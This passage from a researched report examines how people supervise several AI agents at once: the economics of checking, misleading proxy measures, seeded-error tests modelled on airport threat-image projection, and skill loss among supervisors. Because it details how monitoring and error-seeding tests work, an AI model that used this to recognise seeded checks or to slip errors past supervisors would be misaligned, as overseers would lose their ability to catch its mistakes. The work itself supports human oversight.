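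A supervisor can also choose how long to look. In Lijo's model, the chance that an error remains undetected shrinks steadily as the supervisor checks. The supervisor should stop when that chance is too small to justify another minute:

chance of an undetected error at which to stop = average time to find an error ÷ harm

The agents' error rate does not appear in this formula. It affects how long the supervisor needs to check, but not how many errors they should let through. If an agent improves, a rational supervisor will spend less time checking and deliver work with the same defect rate as before, until the agent is so good that checking isn't worthwhile.

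In the earlier example, a 3-minute check catches 60% of errors, which implies an average of 3.3 minutes to find one. If a missed error does harm equivalent to 82 minutes of the supervisor's time, the supervisor should stop looking when the chance of an undetected error falls to 4%. That takes 3 minutes when 10% of outputs contain errors. When 5% do, it takes 44 seconds, and the share of errors caught falls from 60% to 20%. About 4% of outputs are left with an undetected error in both cases. The supervisor who appeared to be neglecting the work may therefore have been responding sensibly to better agents, and a flat defect rate can't show whether they were.

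The answer depends heavily on how much harm a missed error does. If each one wastes ten hours, the supervisor should check each piece for about 7 minutes even with the improved agents, which would catch 89% of errors. Fan-out would then be 2.4, so this supervisor should handle fewer agents than the novice did, despite deciding twice as fast.

Some evidence suggests that people learn to divide their attention sensibly. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated an ideal monitoring pattern for a flight simulation with one automated task, then compared it with earlier experimental data. People with steady, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

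People can also reasonably check less when something else is checking. Anthropic reports that business users who replaced most permission requests with its automated check completed about 25% more pull requests. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 2.4% of those with the automated check involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but higher output with less human checking doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

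### Where the argument fails

Supervisors who save time by skipping checks often don't bear the harm from missed errors. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers who correctly weigh the consequences for themselves but still check less than is best for their employer. Suppose 5% of pieces contain an error, and a missed error wastes ten hours of the company's time but only 20 minutes of the supervisor's. The 3-minute check saves the company 18 minutes on average but saves the supervisor only 36 seconds, so a rational supervisor skips it. Better information about the agents would not change this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about people who intend to be careful but feel that the consequences of a missed defect are remote.

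In Huang and colleagues' model, a slight change in a worker's ability to find errors, or in the quality of the AI, can also make the worker switch abruptly from careful checking to none. A company that expects scrutiny to decline gradually might therefore get no warning before checking stops.

Checking for a rare, severe error can be worthwhile even when a supervisor almost never sees one. Suppose one piece in 50,000 leaks customers' data, and the company loses 10,000 hours of work as a result. A 3-minute check that catches 60% of these leaks saves about 7 minutes per piece on average, so it is worth doing every time. But a supervisor who handles 30 pieces an hour would encounter a leak only about once in ten months of full-time work, and would see nothing in a normal week to suggest that checking is worthwhile. A clean record is weak evidence that leaks are this rare. To be 95% confident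 that they occur less than once in 50,000 pieces, someone would have to check about 150,000 in a row without finding one, and be able to recognise a leak.

**New kinds of error after an update.** Deming's rule assumes that the production process is stable. Papadakis, a quality engineer who tested the rule on manufacturing examples, calls it a critical assumption that control charts monitor the process continuously and that no parts arrive from periods when it was out of control. An update can suddenly make this assumption false. The supervisor in the example may notice if familiar errors double, because they will find 24 a week instead of 12. But the count will stay at 12 if the new errors are of a kind the supervisor doesn't recognise.

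Baudin recommends treating a single defect from a very reliable supplier as proof that something has changed, and inspecting every part until the supplier has solved the problem. That rule is too strict for agents that get 5% of their work wrong, but it would suit new kinds of error.

Trusting an agent too much also does much more harm than trusting it too little. In one of Lijo's examples, finding an error takes five minutes on average. A worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value finishes each task 12 minutes sooner but loses about 34 minutes overall, while one who believes it is ten times its true value loses only 7. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer that checked figures in company briefs. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when they gave the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through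 in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may respond differently, since the AI reviewer was given explicit costs.

A supervisor who decides whether to check each piece of work separately will check too little when agents share errors. Suppose 5% of pieces contain an error, a missed error does 50 minutes of harm, and a 3-minute check catches 60% of errors. Checking one piece saves 1.5 minutes on average, so the supervisor should skip it. But if seven agents run on the same model and all misread the same instruction, catching the mistake once can expose it in all seven pieces, and the check saves up to 10.5 minutes on average. After the first careful check, the other six pieces need less attention.

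Errors can also spread when agents build on unreviewed work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this to the cost comparison by making the harm from each unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that go unreviewed. If errors didn't spread, reviewing nothing would be cheapest whenever the harm per action was below the cost of a review. With spreading, the best policy is to review roughly a fifth of the actions in the paper's low-stakes example, where the harm is about a third of the review cost, and 92% of them when the harm is 80% of the review cost.

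## Measuring oversight capacity as the number of agents grows

The share of errors a supervisor catches determines whether they can safely check less or take on another agent. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can be saturated long before a failure gets through, so a clean record is weak evidence of spare capacity. The direct way to measure the share caught is to put known errors, called seeded errors, into the work and count how many the supervisor catches at each number of agents.

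### Why easier measures mislead

Most companies will start with approval counts, review times and questionnaires, because software already logs the first two and a questionnaire takes only a minute. Researchers often use similar measures. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures.

The approval rate is the easiest number to get, but it doesn't measure how well a supervisor catches errors. A supervisor with a 95% approval rate may have rejected exactly the 5% of the work that was wrong, or a random 5%, which would catch one error in twenty.

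A very high approval rate can be a warning sign. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested one line of code at a time. The tool was designed to occasionally suggest a wrong line, such as an instruction to count down when the student needed to count up. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key also accepted a larger share of the wrong ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a student who accepts every suggestion also accepts every wrong one.

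Review time was a weaker guide. Students who looked at suggestions for longer accepted somewhat fewer wrong ones, but the correlation was only −0.26. Hutchison and colleagues point out that an expert may answer quickly after spotting a bad line at once, while a beginner may take longer because they are trying to understand it. When someone supervises several agents, a long review may also mean they opened a file and then went to help another agent.

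Self-rated workload is usually measured with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate such things as mental demand, time pressure and effort. A supervisor who stops reading the agents' work will feel less pressed and report a lower workload, so a low rating doesn't show that anyone is checking. A high rating is still worth acting on.

The number of agents kept busy can be just as misleading. In the maze experiments, results stopped improving at about six robots, but Crandall and colleagues found that the average person with eight sent more than six into the maze in the first minute. Some people left the extra robots idle, which was the better choice, but many did not. Supervisors may therefore not notice their own limit, and a count of busy robots would have made the overloaded people look the most productive.

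Asking people about their mistakes helps only a little, because they can report only the ones they eventually discovered. In a survey of 116 programmers who use AI, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that 99% had accepted code in which they later found a subtle bug. Those who said they read code carefully reported this less often.

### Confidence, activity and results

Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants missed most of the silent defects in an agent's code, distinguish three kinds of oversight that people tend to treat as one. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, which the researchers measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

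Confidence barely changed from task to task, although the share of defects people caught varied ninefold:

| Task | Silent defects caught | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping class times | 8% | 4.08 |
| Building attendance lists | 25% | 4.08 |
| Tracking the status of machines | 33% | 4.00 |
| Ordering a waiting list | 45% | 4.27 |
| Merging duplicate tags | 50% | 3.83 |
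| Adding up members' bills | 75% | 4.50 |

Each percentage comes from only 11 or 12 attempts, so the figures are imprecise. But you couldn't tell from the confidence ratings alone that people missed 11 of the 12 defects in the first task. Better displays may not help, because the new display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* made people more confident even when they missed an error.

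Activity was also a poor measure of oversight. In 65 of the 71 attempts, people did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but in 23 of those the checks were only generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In the billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds, and the example didn't reveal this. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have immediately seen a balance other than zero. People produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 attempts, but in five of those they looked at it without realising what it meant.

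An activity log would not have shown the participants' improvement either. They did extra checks in about 91% of attempts in both halves of the experiment, but recognised 31% of the defects in the first half and 54% in the second, because they had learned to run better checks. People who fixed a defect also spent more of their time without typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who missed it), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Tracking keystrokes could therefore easily make a company's best reviewers look idle.

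Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost a full point higher for the one they caught. The researchers learned nothing reliable from comparing one person's ratings with another's, or from eye movements or heart rate. A fall in a supervisor's own ratings may therefore be a reason to look more closely, but it can't replace a count of errors caught.

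### What probes and secondary tasks add

A situation-awareness probe is a question to the supervisor about the current state of the work, such as which agents are waiting or which one is editing the payment code. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compares two probe methods. In SAGAT, the experimenter interrupts the work by freezing a simulation, then hides the screens and asks questions. In SPAM, the experimenter asks questions while people keep working, which adds to their workload, and also measures how long they take to answer.

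Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, notes that better situation awareness is associated with better performance and fewer errors, though there is no single standard way to measure it. Probes mainly help to explain why a supervisor of AI agents missed a problem. If a supervisor overlooks a harmful change and can't say which agent was working on that file, they had lost track of the agents. If they knew which agent it was but thought the change was fine, they failed to recognise the error. Supervising fewer agents might help people keep track of them, while failures to recognise errors probably call for training or better information.

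Probes can also change what they measure, since a question about the payment code may prompt the supervisor to check it. Testers should therefore not ask about an agent while it has a seeded error in progress.

A secondary task measures spare attention. While supervising, the person also does something simple, such as answering routine questions from a colleague, and slower answers suggest that the agents are taking up more of their attention. This may show that a supervisor is near their limit before they start to miss errors. But a supervisor who has stopped checking can also answer quickly, so quick answers mean little unless the study also measures the hit rate, the share of errors the supervisor catches.

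### Fake weapons in real luggage

For decades, airports have seeded errors for security officers to catch. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing Threat Image Projection (TIP), which inserts images of guns and other weapons into the X-rays that officers inspect.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that projects stored images of bombs, guns or knives onto X-rays of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. An officer who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the X-ray contained a projected threat. If it did, the officer inspects the X-ray again without the projection; otherwise, someone searches the bag. The system records each projected threat as a hit or a miss.

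Buser and colleagues compared the TIP scores of 468 officers at a European airport with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. For each standard deviation increase in an officer's TIP score, the odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half. But officers caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones. TIP scores are therefore better for comparing people, or the same people at different times, than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

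One likely reason is that some projections are too easy. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate 600 of the images, and 34% looked unrealistic. A bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. Far more images looked unrealistic when the system projected threats onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto bags (8%).

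Over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, officers' average hit rate rose. They may have become more skilful, or they may have come to know the images, since the airport was only sure of replacing a tenth of them each year. As the scores approached 100%, they became less useful for telling officers apart. Each officer had to see 93 projections at first, and 189 by the end, for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers.

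The system also gave no usable false-alarm rate. Officers reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of water, and the records did not separate these from mistaken suspicions. An officer could have raised their hit rate just by becoming more suspicious. Combined images, which experts prepare and check in advance, avoid some of these problems because the experts can remove unrealistic images and include some that contain no threat.

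### A test with seeded errors

A company could run a similar test on people who supervise AI agents:

1. **Choose the errors.** Testers should start with the company's records of real failures, sort them by type and severity, and decide in advance which count as serious. They should include things the agent left out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers, and the seven errors that no reviewer found were all omissions. People may differ, but a missing security check is probably hard for them to notice too.

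2. **Decide when each error enters and when it is too late.** Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error entered 18% of the way through, and the typical gap before it became obvious was 67% of the run. In a one-hour run, that means an error at about minute 11 that stays hidden for some 40 minutes. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, so an attentive supervisor might often have had a chance. Testers should seed errors early as well as in finished work, and set a deadline for each one. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, give the example that sending an email can't be undone, while drafting one can. The deadline for a mistake in the email is therefore the moment it goes out.

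3. **Vary the number of agents and the amount of practice.** Each supervisor might work with two, four, six and eight agents, once after a week on the job and again after six months. The agents and the kinds of task should stay the same. Some sessions could require only monitoring. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* did this with 24 people who watched three to nine simulated self-driving vehicles, because earlier estimates, which ranged from two vehicles to 12, had mixed monitoring with the time people spent intervening.

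4. **Randomise.** Supervisors should face the different numbers of agents in random order, so that tiredness or familiarity doesn't always favour the same one. Chance should also decide which agent makes the error, when it does so, and how severe the error is. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) assigned severities this way to errors in scientific papers, four in each copy. That made it possible to check whether a blatant error distracts from a subtle one, and there was no sign that it did. Those reviewers were AI systems, however, so it is safer to give people one seeded error at a time.

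5. **Include clean work.** Without it, nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate. Somebody has to verify that these pieces really are correct, or a supervisor who finds a genuine mistake in one will appear to have raised a false alarm.

6. **Record what happened.** For each error, testers need to know whether the supervisor opened the work, whether they objected for the right reason, and how long they took after the first sign of trouble. A supervisor who rejects a faulty change because they dislike the variable names hasn't caught the error. Testers should also withhold feedback until the session is over, since it would teach people what the seeds look like.

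### Defining oversight capacity

Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from management, "span of control", for the number of workers one manager can handle. They consider it crucial to establish how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Seeded errors make it possible to turn this into a definition. Oversight capacity is the largest number of agents at which the supervisor still catches a required share of serious errors before the harm becomes irreversible. In symbols,

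oversight capacity = the largest N for which H(n) ≥ h for every tested n up to N

where H(n) is the share of serious errors caught before their deadlines with n agents, and h is the required share. An error that the supervisor spots after the deadline counts as a miss. The company should also set a maximum false-alarm rate, because otherwise a supervisor could qualify by rejecting everything.

Suppose that a company requires 80% and gets these results:

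| Agents | Pieces completed per hour | Serious errors caught | Caught before the deadline | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 92% | 91% | 6% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 84% | 5% |
| 6 | 20 | 83% | 71% | 5% |
| 8 | 22 | 74% | 55% | 4% |

This supervisor's oversight capacity is four agents. It would be eight if measured by output alone, and six if measured by a hit rate that ignores deadlines. The difference between four and six comes entirely from errors that the supervisor noticed too late, so faster alerts might raise the capacity even if the supervisor got no better at spotting errors.

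The result also depends on the work. If the company used these agents only for drafts that someone else reviews before they go out, most deadlines would be later and the same person might qualify to supervise six agents. The required share is a business decision that an experiment can't determine. A company might accept 60% for internal memos and want 95% for payments.

Repeating the test after six months gives a learning curve for oversight capacity. Over that time, a supervisor's fan-out might rise from three to seven while their capacity rises from three to four. Practice would then have helped, but much less than one would infer from their output.

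### How many errors to seed

A reliable answer takes more seeded errors than most people would expect. The number needed under each condition is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates that the test should be able to tell apart. The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference where none exists at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real one. To tell 90% from 80%, n = 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 196, or about 200 seeded errors with four agents and another 200 with six.

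| Hit rates to tell apart | Seeded errors per condition |
|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | about 60 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 |

With only 50 observations per condition, a test would miss a real drop from 90% to 80% about 70% of the time. A company could then wrongly conclude that adding two agents had done no harm.

A single hit rate is uncertain too. If a supervisor catches 170 of 200 errors (85%), the true rate could plausibly be from 80% to 90%. A cautious company would require the bottom of that range to meet its standard.

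The formula treats errors as independent, but those reviewed by the same person are not fully independent, because some people catch more errors than others. Suppose 20 supervisors each review ten seeded errors, and differences between supervisors account for 5% of the variation in whether errors are caught. The company would then need about 45% more errors, or 290. Having the same people work under every condition offsets some of this increase, because the company can compare each person's results with six agents to their own results with four. Each condition also needs a similar mix of error types. With tasks as uneven as those of Dissanayake and colleagues, a few extra billing errors in one condition could look like an effect of the number of agents.

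### How seeding flatters the supervisor

Seeding the agents' work with errors to test supervisors makes errors more common, and people catch a larger share of errors when they are more frequent. The test can therefore overstate the share that supervisors catch in an ordinary week.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that seeded items also change how people judge the rest. On a phone app, users competed for small prizes by judging whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. A third of the images were test items, on which users were scored and got feedback. When the researchers increased the share of test items showing cancerous cells from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms, even though the share of cancerous cells among those images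 stayed at 20%. A company that counts how many real errors its supervisors catch during a seeding test would therefore overestimate how many they catch after the test ends.

The distortion can be large. Suppose Reviewer A from the earlier example uses the standard rule for the best threshold to adjust to different error rates.

| Share of work with an error | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
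| 20% | 94% | 29% |
| 10% | 88% | 18% |
| 5% | 80% | 10% |
| 1% | 53% | 2% |

Suppose a supervisor's agents normally get 1% of their work wrong, and the supervisor catches 53% of those errors. If the company tests the supervisor on work with errors in 20% of the pieces, it will record a hit rate of 94%. Testing at the normal 1% error rate would avoid this overestimate, but a test with 200 errors would then require 20,000 pieces of work, which would take 1,000 hours to check at 20 pieces an hour.

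Testing at several higher error rates requires fewer pieces of work. At rates of 20%, 10% and 5%, the company needs 7,000 pieces in total to get 200 errors at each rate. It then converts each hit rate with the z function from signal detection theory, which gives 1.58, 1.19 and 0.84. It plots these values against the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to faulty work, which is 1.39, 2.20 and 2.94. The points lie on a line that falls by 0.47 for each unit increase in the logarithm. If the line is extended to an error rate of 1%, where the logarithm is 4.60, it falls to about 0.06, which corresponds to a hit rate of 53%.

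Real supervisors won't follow the rule this neatly, so the company has to use the slope in its own data, and the estimate becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the rates tested. If the points don't lie on a line, or if sensitivity changes between rates, the company needs at least one test at a much lower rate. It should also keep each rate in place long enough for supervisors to get used to it. The agents' natural errors count towards the total, so if the company wants a 5% error rate and its agents already get 1% wrong, it should seed 4%.

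The correction matters a great deal for a claim that a supervisor catches 80% of serious errors in ordinary work, but less for a comparison between supervising four agents and supervising six, if errors are equally common in both conditions.

### Objections to seeding

Supervisors may learn to recognise seeded errors, as airport officers did. If every seeded error is a deleted test or an odd file name, people will look for those, and the hit rate will measure how well they know the test. Testers can check for this by asking reviewers to tell seeded errors from real ones. If reviewers do much better than chance, the seeded errors need to be more realistic. It is best to base new errors on recent incidents and use each one only once.

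A seeded error could do real damage if the supervisor misses it. With several agents, another agent might build on the faulty work before anyone removes it. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers avoided this by changing only the displayed command. That works for approval requests, but not for a fault in a long program that the supervisor is supposed to run and test, which requires a separate copy of the system where nothing can reach customers. People may be less careful in the copy because they know nothing is at stake, so a sensible compromise is to use live work for errors that software can reliably remove and the copy for the rest.

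Testing four numbers of agents at two levels of practice makes eight conditions. With 200 seeded errors in each, the test needs 1,600 errors. If 10% of the work contains an error, that takes 16,000 pieces, or about 40 hours for each of 20 supervisors. Most of the pieces can be real work that the supervisors would have reviewed anyway, but somebody has to write the errors and verify the clean pieces. A company can greatly reduce the work by testing only its current number of agents and the next number up. For low-stakes work, even that smaller test may cost more than the errors do.

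The company should also tell supervisors that it seeds errors. Hutchison and colleagues did not warn their students, because a warning would have defeated the purpose, and a university ethics board approved the deception. Few employers have such a board, and staff who discover a secret test may stop trusting the next one. Airport officers know about the projections but not which bags will contain them. Telling supervisors probably makes them more careful, which raises the hit rate, but the increase should be about the same with four agents as with six.

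Some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, and at the airport they studied, reaching that level took between 159 and 324 projections per officer. A company with ten seeded errors per supervisor can pool the results to decide how many agents supervisors should have, but ten errors are too few to rank individual supervisors fairly.

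The hardest objection is that testers can only seed errors they have thought of. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every possible failure of an agent in advance, because agents are built to handle situations without step-by-step instructions. Wang and colleagues analysed a run with a failure that few testers would have listed. The agent had to get information from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited for a reply for the remaining 81 turns.

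Companies can learn something about such errors from their logs. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counted the errors that arose naturally while one person worked with a team of agents. In three experiments, the person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors by agents other than the lead agent. Another agent often corrected an error before the person could, and such a count probably leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so these percentages are not hit rates.

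A thorough audit of approved work can find some of the errors that no tester thought to seed. Suppose a supervisor reviews 1,000 pieces and rejects 40, of which 30 were faulty. A specialist then spends as long as necessary on a random 200 of the 960 approved pieces and finds four errors. That suggests about 19 errors in all the approved work, which means the supervisor caught 30 of about 49, a hit rate of 61%. With only four errors found, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%, so an audit of this size is much less precise than a seeding test. It also finds only errors the specialist can recognise, but testers can add each new kind to the next round of seeds.

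## Keeping the ability to detect errors

Audits and error-seeding tests can show that supervisors are missing more errors, but somebody still has to be able to recognise those errors. Tiredness lowers detection within hours, and a break can restore it. Losing the skill needed to judge the work takes longer and is probably harder to reverse, and some supervisors may never acquire that skill.

### How people lose the skill

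Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant leaves the operator to monitor the process and take over when something goes wrong. But skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator who has only monitored for years may now be inexperienced. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because the process is probably behaving strangely.

Classroom teaching can't fully replace practice, because people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have the same skills. Software may be in a similar position, because a developer who wrote code for ten years can use that experience to judge an agent's work, while someone who supervises agents from their first day at work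 won't have that experience to use.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

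The AI may not have caused this drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose their skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed. Many of the extra patients came from waiting lists and may have had fewer growths. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed.

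A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after, though the margin of error allows for a drop to about 23%. The AI also hadn't helped these doctors while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much.

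Both results could be right if AI lowers doctors' attention for as long as they use it, without destroying their skill. The Polish doctors were still using it on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. But even a temporary effect would matter for people who supervise AI agents, because these people rarely stop using AI.

Pilots seem to retain some skills better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation off. Their hand flying was mostly intact, though few of them practised it without any aids. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Only one pilot flew an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a navigation error.

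The pilots were also better at noticing a fault than at dealing with it. When the researchers made one altimeter lag, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but the five who didn't compare it with the other altimeters all strayed from their assigned altitude. The study can't prove that the pilots had once been better, because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers. Hand-flying skills may fade too, since *Flying the Needles* (2016) found that the accuracy of 126 airline pilots' manual landing approaches varied with their level of practice and training.

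Judging an agent's work has more in common with navigation and diagnosis than with hand flying, so it probably needs regular practice.

Studies of learning with AI give mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned to use a new code library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. The loss was greater for those who delegated the work than for those who stayed engaged with it. But in a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised the scores people later got without it, mainly for those who had asked it to explain things.

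How people use AI therefore seems to matter a great deal, but participants in both trials chose how to use it, so the more motivated learners may have chosen better methods. Delegating most of the work was associated with worse results, and someone who supervises several agents has to delegate most of it. A quiz measures knowledge of a library, and the ability to find errors in someone else's code may hold up better or worse than that knowledge.

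Some employees at Anthropic say they are losing skills. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Several worried that they no longer learned how a system worked by struggling with it. One was more concerned about being unable to supervise Claude safely than about being unable to code alone. A senior engineer said they mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, and would worry more if they were earlier in their career.

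Others were relaxed about losing coding skills. One said that their skills were fading but could come back if necessary, and another argued that "getting rusty" matters only if coding returns to the way it was. That is a reasonable view of writing code, but supervisors need to be able to judge code now. These are opinions from Anthropic employees who volunteered to talk to the company, which did not test anyone's skills.

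### Training and feedback

Studies of people who supervise AI agents support only some of the possible remedies. Support for the others comes from research in older fields or from calculation.

| Remedy | Where the evidence comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training with automation failures | Simulated process plant | Preparing realistic failures |
| Feedback on missed errors | AI agents, airport screening | More false alarms |
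| Regular unaided work | Indirect evidence from pilots and doctors | Lost output |
| Rotation and shorter sessions | Radar-like tasks, drones | Handovers |
| Staged increases in agents | Air traffic control practice | Testing time |
| More informative requests | AI agents | Slower decisions |
| Review ordered by risk | Calculation | Less attention to "safe" work |
| Automated check of routine actions | AI agents | Harder cases left for people |

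Letting people see automation fail is more effective than warning them that it can. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer fail on rare occasions during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others. This is encouraging, but the study was too small to show how many more errors people would catch after such training.

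The practice failures also have to be varied. Seven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study said their airline training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the simulated failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines practise the same few familiar failures. Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. For someone supervising a coding agent, one such strategy might be to compare the list of changed files with the original request, which can reveal many kinds of overreach.

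Bainbridge also warns against making automation fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. This is a reason to keep most practice errors in separate training sessions. Seeded errors in live work are less of a problem if supervisors know that the company plants some and learn afterwards which ones they were.

Some evidence suggests that feedback on missed errors helps people who work with AI agents. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, though ordinary practice may explain part of this. Useful feedback would show which sign the supervisor overlooked and what check would have revealed the error. For example, a supervisor would learn much more from "a charge followed by an equal refund leaves the wrong balance" than from "you missed an error in the billing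 code".

Constant feedback can make people more reluctant to object when errors are rare, so a short burst of seeded errors with feedback, perhaps at the start of a shift, should work better. Such a burst helped the airport screeners described earlier, but it can also increase false alarms. A company would have to find out how soon the benefit fades.

### Regular unaided work

Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend scheduled periods when doctors work without AI. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, since good results with it can hide a loss of skill.

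Some people choose to work without automation on their own initiative. One Anthropic engineer occasionally doesn't use Claude on a problem it could easily solve, to stay sharp. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present.

The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that unaided work is enough. After the doctors began using AI, they still did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies without it. If the AI caused the drop in detection, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it. Frequent practice may preserve a skill without making people pay attention.

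What people practise probably matters as much as how often. Casner and colleagues found that pilots' hand flying held up better than their navigation and diagnosis, so a supervisor's unaided time is better spent on finding the cause of a bug or reviewing code without the agent's explanation than on routine typing. Half a day of this practice every two weeks would take 5% of a full-time supervisor's hours.

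A less demanding option is to stay mentally involved while the agents work. Airline crews are supposed to check the flight computer's descent point with a rough calculation of their own. A supervisor could similarly write down which files should change before opening the agent's result. Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors, which fits the idea that active monitoring preserves skill. But the distracted pilots may simply have been worse at navigation that day. The researchers also aren't sure that people can learn to monitor reliable automation much better.

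### Shorter sessions and staged increases

Mitchell and colleagues say companies should rotate the people who oversee agents and train them to recognise fatigue, but don't test either measure. The evidence for shorter sessions comes mainly from experiments with dials and drones. Anthropic's testers did worse after many requests, so limiting the number of requests might be more useful than limiting hours.

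Rotating supervisors requires handovers, which simple monitoring experiments leave out. Bainbridge writes that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. If a handover takes 15 minutes, a person who then supervises for half an hour spends a third of their time on handovers. With two-hour sessions, the share falls to 11%. The new supervisor may also miss an error because only the previous one knew what the agent was supposed to do.

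It may therefore be better to vary each supervisor's tasks than to rotate supervisors. A supervisor could direct agents for an hour, pause them for half an hour to review finished work, and then do a task unaided. This lets supervisors retain their knowledge of the work and gives them a break from answering requests. The agents would be idle for part of the day, which usually matters less for software than for drones.

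Companies could also stop treating high output as proof that someone is ready for more agents, and instead require supervisors to pass a test with seeded errors before moving from four agents to six. Air traffic controllers similarly earn certification for one position at a time. After a major update to the agents, supervisors would return to four and retake the test.

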